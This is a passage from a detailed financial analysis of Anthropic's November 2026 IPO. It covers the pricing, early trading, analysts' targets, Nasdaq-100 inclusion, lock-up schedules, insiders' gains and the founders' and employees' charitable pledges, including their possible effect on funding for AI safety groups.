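Most of the decline came before the election. The November shocks lowered expectations by about another $200 billion, but orders during the roadshow reversed that, and the final price was at the upper end of what bankers had expected at the start of the month. The shocks therefore explain the low range much better than they explain the gap between $2 trillion and $1.49 trillion.

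A weak market probably still cost Anthropic something. When it set its price, the Nasdaq 100 was 13% below its peak of early October. If Anthropic's valuation had simply fallen in line with the index, $2 trillion would have become

$2 trillion × 0.87 = $1.74 trillion.

On this rough measure, the market accounts for about half of the decline, or about three quarters if the decline is measured from $1.8 trillion. The true effect could be larger, since shares of young, fast-growing companies tend to fall more than the index.

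Part of the remaining shortfall is due to the slower growth that Anthropic disclosed at its investor day. The final price was 18 times the October run rate, while investors in May had paid 21 times. At the May multiple, Anthropic would have been worth $1.7 trillion.

It is also doubtful that enough investors would ever have bought shares at a $2 trillion valuation. Two large investors had already preferred $1.5 trillion in September, before the investor day and the sell-off. Anthropic formally proposed only the valuation implied by its price range, and it sold shares above that range.

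Caution clearly affected the price range, as Zell suggested, and it may have affected the final price too. Each additional dollar per share would have brought Anthropic about $1.1 billion. At $100, near the lowest price discussed in October, it would have received almost $19 billion more if investors had still bought every share. The size of the order book suggests a higher price may have been possible, but padded orders at around $80 are weak evidence of demand at $100.

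## The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November 2026, 34% above the $83 offering price. They climbed to $115.10, then dropped to about $97 roughly half an hour after the first trade. They closed the day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026). SpaceX had opened 11% above its offering price in June and closed its first day up 19%, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

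### A few minutes above $2 trillion

The opening trade gave Anthropic the $2 trillion valuation of October's reports, but only on the fully diluted count. With the extra stock that Anthropic sold at pricing, that count is about 18.2 billion shares, against 13.4 billion that already exist:

18.2 billion × $111.50 ≈ $2.03 trillion

13.4 billion × $111.50 ≈ $1.49 trillion.

Any price above about $110 puts the fully diluted valuation over $2 trillion. On existing shares alone, the price would have to reach $149.

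| Date | Price | Basic valuation | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.03 trillion |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | $1.54 trillion | $2.09 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.19 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $1.17 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
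| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| 25 November, close | about $82.79 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| 27 November, close | about $91.88 | $1.23 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.43 trillion | $1.94 trillion |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $1.50 trillion | $2.03 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.62 trillion | $2.20 trillion |

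The closing prices for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the next sessions' percentage gains. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market value of $1.58 trillion for 3 December. That implies about 13.1 billion shares, which was the count before Anthropic enlarged the sale.

### Did Anthropic drag down the other AI stocks?

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, was up more than 1% shortly after Anthropic began trading but ended the day 2.3% lower. Nvidia and AMD led a fall in chip stocks. On Friday 20 November the index fell another 5.3%, Nvidia fell 14%, and Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91.

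Mark Hackett, a strategist at the insurer Nationwide, thought Anthropic's fall from its opening price had pulled down other AI companies. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) quotes him but also lists causes unrelated to the IPO. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left that month, credit was tightening, and on the Friday Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) adds that investors saw a 94% chance of an interest rate rise in December. The S&P 500 had also been falling for four days before Anthropic's first trade.

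Some funds may have sold chip stocks to pay for their Anthropic shares, since payment was due that Friday. But Bomey's figures imply that Nvidia lost around $450 billion of market value in that one session, nearly five times the size of the IPO. This suggests that Nvidia's own troubles were the main cause, though a modest amount of selling can cause a loss that large when few people want to buy.

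Monday 23 November supports that reading. Nvidia's board brought Huang back, and by the afternoon the S&P 500 was up about 4%, Oracle 12% and CoreWeave 21%. Anthropic was down 4% at the time and closed at $87.64. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) explains that Oracle and CoreWeave sell computing capacity, so confidence in Nvidia helps them more directly than it helps a company that rents it. That explains why Anthropic would gain less, but hardly why it fell. Moadel also points to the insiders' shares that would soon come onto the market, which is plausible but a guess.

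### Below the offering price

Anthropic's shares fell that week to a low of $73.85, 11% below the offering price and 36% below the first-day high. The low probably came on Tuesday or Wednesday, since the shares were still above $85 on Monday afternoon. The underwriters had already covered their short position, so they did not need to buy shares.

Investors in the May funding round had paid about $59 a share, adjusted for the later split, so they were up about 25% even at the low.

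The causes of this fall are unclear. Suppliers' shares were falling again by Wednesday, but Anthropic closed higher that day (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). So Anthropic's stock moved in the opposite direction to its suppliers' twice in its first week. Cheaper compute would hurt suppliers and help Anthropic, which could explain the difference, but two days are too few to establish a pattern.

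### The rally

Wednesday's gain was the first of six in a row. On Friday 27 November, the first session after Thanksgiving, Anthropic rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.31% (*Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, from EconoTimes). Chip stocks rose too, so part of the gain reflected more optimism about AI in general. Trading is usually thin on the Friday after the holiday, which can exaggerate price changes.

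The biggest rise came on Monday 30 November, when Anthropic gained 15.86% and closed above $100 for the first time. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45%, so the reason was probably specific to Anthropic. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) mentions two possible reasons, Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing AI and an expected cybersecurity announcement.

The essay is an odd reason for a rally, because in it Amodei asked for a law limiting the speed of AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January. Investors may have liked the prospect of clear rules or ignored the essay. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer.

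The cybersecurity news is a more likely explanation for the rise. On the same Monday, researchers posted four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said an internal Claude research model had discovered the results. Two days later, Anthropic and seven other technology companies called for a faster move to newer encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that on 3 December shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were each up about 17%, while shares linked to cryptocurrencies fell. Investors were clearly trading on the encryption news that day. Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $123.18 before closing at $121.04, up 8%.

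It is harder to say why the discoveries should make Anthropic more valuable. Cloudflare called the work theoretical and said it did not affect the encryption now in use. Nobody pays Anthropic for the work either. But the discoveries are evidence of what its unreleased models can do, and those models may eventually bring in revenue.

Anthropic's stock gained 34% in the week to 2 December, more than the AI stocks CoreWeave (23%) and its competitor Nebius (18%), according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026).

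OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was struggling to raise money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, partly because Anthropic had gone public at a lower valuation than expected. On Friday 4 December, AI stocks fell on reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8%, after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

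OpenAI's weak sales would be good for Anthropic if OpenAI's customers were switching to Claude. But if businesses were becoming less willing to pay for AI at all, Anthropic's own growth would soon slow too.

### The first analysts

Nearly all of the first analysts to rate the stock recommended buying it. The table shows the valuations implied by their price targets, which are usually forecasts for about a year ahead.

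| Firm | Published | Price target | Fully diluted valuation at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Street Research | 17 November | $105 | $1.91 trillion |
| Citizens | 19 November | $125 | $2.28 trillion |
| Needham | 19 November | $150 | $2.73 trillion |
| Melius | 19 November | $155 | $2.82 trillion |
| Wedbush | 24 November | $120 | $2.18 trillion |
| Baird | week of 30 November | about $124 | $2.26 trillion |

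By 2 December, analysts' average price target was $131.09, and 14 of 17 recommended buying the stock. None of the analysts tracked by the data company FactSet recommended selling.

The six firms in the table probably did not help sell the shares in the IPO. US brokerage rules bar firms that took part in an IPO from publishing research on the company for at least ten days, and banks customarily wait 25. Five of the six published before the ten days were up, and Baird published before the 25 were. Given the 25-day custom, analysts at the 22 underwriting banks will probably start publishing in mid-December. Firms that did not work on the IPO avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but brokers also earn commissions when clients trade the stock, and some may hope to work on Anthropic's next share sale.

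The forecasts behind the targets differ widely. *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that New Street expects revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030. That is above the bull case in Rolfes's PitchBook note, yet New Street has the lowest target in the table. Its analysts must either expect thinner profits than the others do or value those profits at a lower multiple.

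Melius expects Anthropic to earn more than $5 a share in the long run, with an operating margin above 30%, according to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. Its target price of $155 is 31 times a profit of $5 a share, which Anthropic may not reach until about 2030. Needham estimates that the world spends $56 trillion a year on labour and thinks the AI market could reach a tenth of that (中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026)).

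Citizens expects Anthropic's revenue to rise from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). The risks the bank names include unexpected behaviour by AI models and competition from cheap open-weight ones.

The research firm New Constructs estimated in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its fully diluted valuation at the IPO.

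By 3 December the shares had risen above the price targets of New Street and Wedbush, the more cautious of the firms that recommended buying. Each firm would have to raise its target or explain why clients should still buy.

### Index funds and futures

After the market closed on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. The index covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange. Under a rule Nasdaq introduced earlier in 2026, a large newly listed company can join after 15 trading days instead of several months.

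Joining an index can raise a share price because funds that copy the index have to buy the stock, whatever it costs. More than $800 billion tracks the Nasdaq-100. Funds may buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, including $4.5 billion for the Invesco QQQ fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence has a lower estimate of $4.6 billion.

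Neither sum is large for this stock. At $121.04, $6 billion buys

$6 billion ÷ $121.04 ≈ 50 million shares,

less than half of the 118 million that had already changed hands by early afternoon on 3 December. The funds will do much of their buying at around the same time, however, which could move the price for a day or so. Traders who know this can also buy beforehand and sell to the funds, so some of the effect comes early. The stock rose about 2% in after-hours trading, which added roughly $32 billion to the basic valuation, more than five times what the funds may spend. The announcement can't have caused that day's earlier 8% gain, although some investors may have anticipated it.

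CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, plans to launch futures on Anthropic's stock on the same day. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, and traders need to deposit only part of the contract's value.

Futures make it easier to bet that a share price will fall. A trader making that bet normally borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Borrowing can be difficult or expensive soon after an IPO, when insiders still hold most of the stock. With a future, the trader doesn't need to borrow shares. The dealer on the other side will often sell shares to offset its risk, which pushes the price down. If most traders bet on a rise, dealers buy shares instead and push the price up.

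Trading on a deposit can make price swings larger. Suppose a trader puts down $20 for a future on a $100 share. If the share falls to $90, the trader has lost half the deposit and the broker asks for more money. Traders who can't pay have to close their positions, which adds to the selling.

### How much the prices reveal

Whether Anthropic appears to have sold its stock too cheaply depends on which day's share price is used. The company issued about 1.1 billion new shares in the IPO, at a price the banks had to choose without knowing how the stock would trade. At the first closing price, it could have raised another $15.6 billion. On 25 November the stock closed slightly below $83, which suggested the company had charged a little too much. By 3 December the apparent loss from underpricing was $42 billion.

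The same problem affects estimates of what the company is worth. Between the low of $73.85 and the close of $121.04, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation rose by about $860 billion in little more than a week. On the assumptions used earlier (a 12% yearly return, a 30% profit margin and a price of 25 times earnings in 2030), the lower valuation requires revenue of about $280 billion in 2030 and the higher one about $460 billion. Anthropic published no new accounts in that time, and nothing else that happened seems important enough to change a careful forecast of 2030 revenue by $180 billion.

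The price also reflects trading in only about 8% of existing shares, because most other holders could not yet sell freely. Investors who thought the stock was too expensive had few ways to act on that view, which can keep a price high until more shares become available.

The trading provides some evidence about October's plan. Many people had doubted that anyone would buy Anthropic's stock at a $2 trillion valuation, but on 2 and 3 December investors bought tens of millions of shares at about that valuation or higher. However, they paid 27 times the October run rate, compared with 18 times at the IPO, and selling that many shares at that price is much easier than selling a billion at once.

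## Who gained from the listing

At the IPO price of $83, Anthropic's seven founders held about $138 billion of stock, and its employees reportedly had $232 billion. Amazon and Google together held shares worth more than twice as much as the founders'. Very little of this was cash, because the founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in the IPO, and they received about $2.0 billion.

### The founders

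Anthropic's prospectus lists each founder's holding at the end of September 2026, and *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reproduces the figures. The table subtracts the shares each founder sold in the IPO.

| Founder | Shares after the IPO | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 240.8 million | $20.0 billion | $29.1 billion |
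| Christopher Olah | 239.5 million | $19.9 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 239.0 million | $19.8 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Jack Clark | 238.9 million | $19.8 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 228.4 million | $19.0 billion | $27.6 billion |
| **Total** | **1,662 million** | **$138 billion** | **$201 billion** |

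These values are slightly too high because about 1% of each holding is in stock options, which the founders have to pay to turn into shares. Benjamin Mann, an early employee often called a co-founder, isn't in the ownership table, so the size of his stake is unknown.

In October, Lichtenberg calculated that each founder would have $27 billion to $29 billion if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion. Their shares were worth much less than that at the IPO price, but reached that range after two weeks of trading.

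Between 2023 and the IPO, each founder's stake in Anthropic shrank by more than three-quarters, but its value rose about 70-fold. According to *anthropic follow the money*, an anonymous compilation of press reports by alimcforever, each founder owned more than 6% of the company in 2023 and more than 2% in January 2025. Lichtenberg puts each stake at about 1.4% before the IPO. A 6% stake was worth $276 million in May 2023, when Anthropic was valued at $4.6 billion.

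### What the founders sold

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the IPO. The total of 23,648,646 divides exactly by seven:

23,648,646 ÷ 7 = 3,378,378 shares each

3,378,378 × $83 ≈ $280 million each.

The founders evidently agreed to take out $250 million each, which is what 3,378,378 shares come to at $74, the middle of the planned price range. They each received $30 million more because the price was higher. Each of them sold only about 1.4% of their stock.

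Krishna Rao, the finance chief, reportedly sold about $75 million of stock. He can't have sold any in the offering, because seven equal blocks account for every existing share sold there. As an officer who isn't a founder, however, he could have been eligible to sell on the exchange from the first day of trading.

Anthropic had considered letting more people sell shares. In August it was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO, possibly in return for longer lock-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. In the end, the founders sold stock and had the longest lock-up.

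### The employees

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined value of employees' stock at $232 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the listing, so the average is $44 million each, or about $18 million if the total includes the founders' shares. A typical employee has much less than either average, because early employees received their stock when it was very cheap.

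Most of the value at $83 a share existed before the IPO. In May, six months earlier, investors had paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for the later split, or about 70% of that price. Some employees had also sold stock earlier. In May 2025, Anthropic let eligible staff sell up to 20% of their holdings at a valuation of $61.5 billion.

Investors who bought at the same valuation two months before the buyback had about 15 times their money at the IPO price, so an employee who sold $100,000 of stock in the buyback would have had roughly $1.5 million if they had kept it.

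Employees who wait to sell can lose money, though. Pau's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* gives the example of Cerebras, an AI chip maker that had gone public about six months earlier. Its shares had fallen sharply by early November, and employees who had kept theirs lost money along with investors who bought in the IPO. Anthropic's employees have an extra reason to sell some stock, since their salaries also depend on Anthropic.

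### The early backers, and the stake FTX sold

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, may have gained more than any other individual outside the company. 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, puts his stake at about 1%. A pre-IPO stake of that size was worth about $14 billion at $83 a share.

Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX had a much bigger stake and lost it. FTX invested about $500 million in 2022 and went bankrupt later that year. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the private-share marketplace Augment, reports that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million, but that sum covers only the first of two sales. The second brought in about $452 million, for a total of $1.34 billion.

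It is tempting to take 8% of $1.5 trillion and conclude that FTX missed out on $120 billion. But Anthropic has issued billions of shares since 2024, so the same stock is now a much smaller part of the company. The number of shares gives a better estimate. The buyers paid $30 each, which is $3 after the ten-for-one split:

$1.34 billion ÷ $3 ≈ 445 million shares

445 million × $83 ≈ $37 billion.

That would be about 2.4% of Anthropic today, and more than twice the roughly $15 to $16 billion that FTX expected to pay all its creditors. The managers' decision was still reasonable in 2024. They had to turn assets into cash for people who had lost their savings, and keeping a large stake in one unprofitable start-up would have risked those people's money.

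Much of the gain FTX missed went to the buyers of its Anthropic shares. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought $500 million of them. If it kept them all, they were worth almost $14 billion at the IPO price.

### The venture funds

No venture capital firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic, but several made more on it than most firms have made in their entire history. The table combines figures from 金融界, Quiroz-Gutierrez and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. The value at $83 is an estimate where only an older valuation or a percentage was available.

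| Investor | Amount invested | Value at about $83 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | more than $1 billion | $25 billion | up to 25 |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | | $25 billion | |
| Iconiq | more than $6 billion | $24 billion | up to 4 |
| GIC (Singapore's state fund) | more than $4.5 billion | $14 billion | about 3 |
| Sequoia Capital | $3 billion | $14 billion | about 5 |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | | $10 billion | |
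| Spark Capital | $75 million in 2023 | $9.9 billion | see below |
| Sound Ventures | $435 million | $7 billion | 16 |

Menlo's figure is the least certain. An earlier report put its stake at $14 billion at the May price, which would be about $20 billion at $83 a share.

Spark's investment is a good example of what dilution does to a return. In May 2023 it put in $75 million, its largest cheque ever, when Anthropic's valuation was about $4.6 billion:

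$75 million ÷ $4.6 billion ≈ 1.6% of the company.

By October 2026 its stake was worth $7 billion at the May price of $58.90 a share:

$7 billion ÷ $58.90 ≈ 119 million shares

119 million × $83 ≈ $9.9 billion.

Spark's $75 million investment had grown about 130-fold, to $9.9 billion, while Anthropic's valuation had risen about 330-fold. Spark gained less because its stake had shrunk from 1.6% to roughly 0.65% as Anthropic kept selling shares to new investors and giving them to employees.

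Even 130 times is probably too high an estimate of the return on Spark's original investment. If FTX's 445 million shares were 8% of Anthropic in 2024, the company had about 5.6 billion shares at the time. Spark's 1.6% could then have been at most about 91 million shares, worth $7.6 billion at $83 each. Spark presumably bought the rest of its shares later, so its first investment would have returned about 100 times the original amount.

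Later investors still did well. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, retells a TechCrunch story about Notable Capital, which normally backs very young companies. In March 2025 the firm put about 10% of the American part of a fund into Anthropic at a valuation of $61.5 billion, the highest it had paid in 25 years. At the time, OpenAI was ahead, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheap model. A return of 15 times on 10% of the money pays back that part of the fund one and a half times over, even if every other investment fails.

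Faisal also says GIC made about 15 times its money. That can't be true of its whole investment, because 15 times $4.5 billion is more than $67 billion, and GIC owns only about 1% of Anthropic. At best, the figure applies to GIC's earliest purchase.

Venture firms mostly invest other people's money, so most of these gains belong to pension funds, universities and foundations. The firms typically keep about a fifth of the profit. Menlo's partners would therefore keep almost $5 billion of a $24 billion gain. The early investments were risky. Anthropic had hardly any revenue when Menlo first invested in 2023, and Bessemer's investors wrote in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money.

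### When insiders can sell

Most of these people can turn their paper gains into cash only as the lock-up ends. MarketWatch lists the number of shares in each early release, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the later dates.

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders |
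| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| By mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | most other holders' remaining shares, and some of the founders' |
| By mid-November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | the rest of the founders' shares |

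The first release allowed early staff to sell shares, but some reports treated it as a sale. Dina wrote that they had sold $25 billion of stock in the first week. That is probably the limit on what they could sell, since 315 million shares at $83 are worth about $26 billion. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and nobody outside the company knows how many came from employees.

By 2 February, about 1.6 billion insider shares will have been released from lock-up, bringing the total that can trade to about 2.75 billion, compared with the 1.127 billion sold in the IPO. The release after the annual results will be larger than all the earlier releases combined. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares in total, including stock that employees and noteholders have yet to receive.

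Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expected this supply to hold down the share price for a year. The shares rose by more than a third in the following two weeks, but this is weak evidence against his forecast because no further shares had been released yet. On 15 December, insiders will be free to sell about six times as many shares as index funds are expected to buy when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 six days later.

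The effect should be smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Traders have known the dates since November, so the price probably already reflects some of the selling. Many holders will also keep their stock, and the founders can't sell most of theirs until well into 2027. The clearest danger is a release that comes just after bad results, when many people want to sell at once.

### Taxes and San Francisco

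The early sales give a rough idea of how much tax California might collect. The state taxes capital gains as ordinary income, at up to 13.3%. If all seven founders live there and paid almost nothing for their shares, their IPO sales will bring in about $260 million.

Employees could add much more to California's tax revenue. If they had sold all 315 million of their released shares at $83 and paid the top state rate on the full amount, California would have received about $3.5 billion. The actual amount is surely lower, since some employees didn't sell, some live in other states, and some had already paid tax when they received their stock.

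The only firm figure for San Francisco is the $50 million Anthropic has promised to Bay Area charities through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and other local groups.

### Plans to give most of it away

The founders have promised to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, worth about $110 billion at the IPO price. Each would still keep almost $4 billion. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. Dario Amodei has started by putting about 4.6 million shares, worth $380 million at $83 a share, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later.

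Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share from longer-serving employees and one for each share from newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the IPO price, charity receives 4,000 shares, worth $332,000. About half of the staff take part.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged $23 billion of stock and Anthropic will add about $53 billion. Anthropic would therefore add an average of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher matching rate.

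The third source is Anthropic. In October it set up the Public Benefit Fund and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations.

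Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. According to TechCrunch, the rise is measured from the $83 IPO price, so the board can make the first addition at $124.50. On 3 December the shares reached $123.18, about 1% short. An extra 2% at $124.50 would be worth roughly $45 billion.

The fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth a total of about $136 billion at the IPO price, compared with the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Adding the founders' pledges brings the total to about a sixth of Anthropic.

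Some of these promises are firmer than others. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic still controls its shares, and there is no timetable for spending them. Employees' donations are closer to reaching charities, but many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The money can then stay in a donor-advised fund for years, because the law sets no minimum payout.

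Other shareholders pay for part of this giving. The fund's stock and the matching shares total about 1.4 billion shares, or nearly 8% of the company on a fully diluted basis.

### AI safety groups and one company's shares

AI safety groups are likely to receive a good deal of this money, since many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they worried about dangerous AI. Several people at the company also have close ties to philanthropic organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which was for years the largest funder of AI safety research.

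Even a small fraction of the employees' pledges and the matching shares would greatly increase philanthropic funding for AI safety. Together they were worth about $66 billion at the IPO price, and 1% of that is $660 million. Before the listing, philanthropists probably spent no more than a few hundred million dollars a year on AI safety.

A field that expanded using this money would depend heavily on one stock. Anthropic's shares fell 36% from their high to their low within a week of listing, and a group that had hired staff in expectation of promised donations could not have cut its costs that quickly. There is also a conflict of interest, because some of these groups test Anthropic's models or campaign for laws that would slow AI down, and their donors might have less to give if they succeeded.

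A charity can solve the first problem by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and spending the cash over several years. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because donors who still own Anthropic stock will decide next year's grants.

On the other hand, AI safety groups already depended on very few donors. Two of the most important, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. More than 2,000 employees deciding separately are less likely than a single foundation to all drop a group that criticizes Anthropic at once. Some may even want to fund such groups.

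Groups that assess Anthropic would have more reason to refuse money from the Public Benefit Fund, because the company they are assessing controls it.
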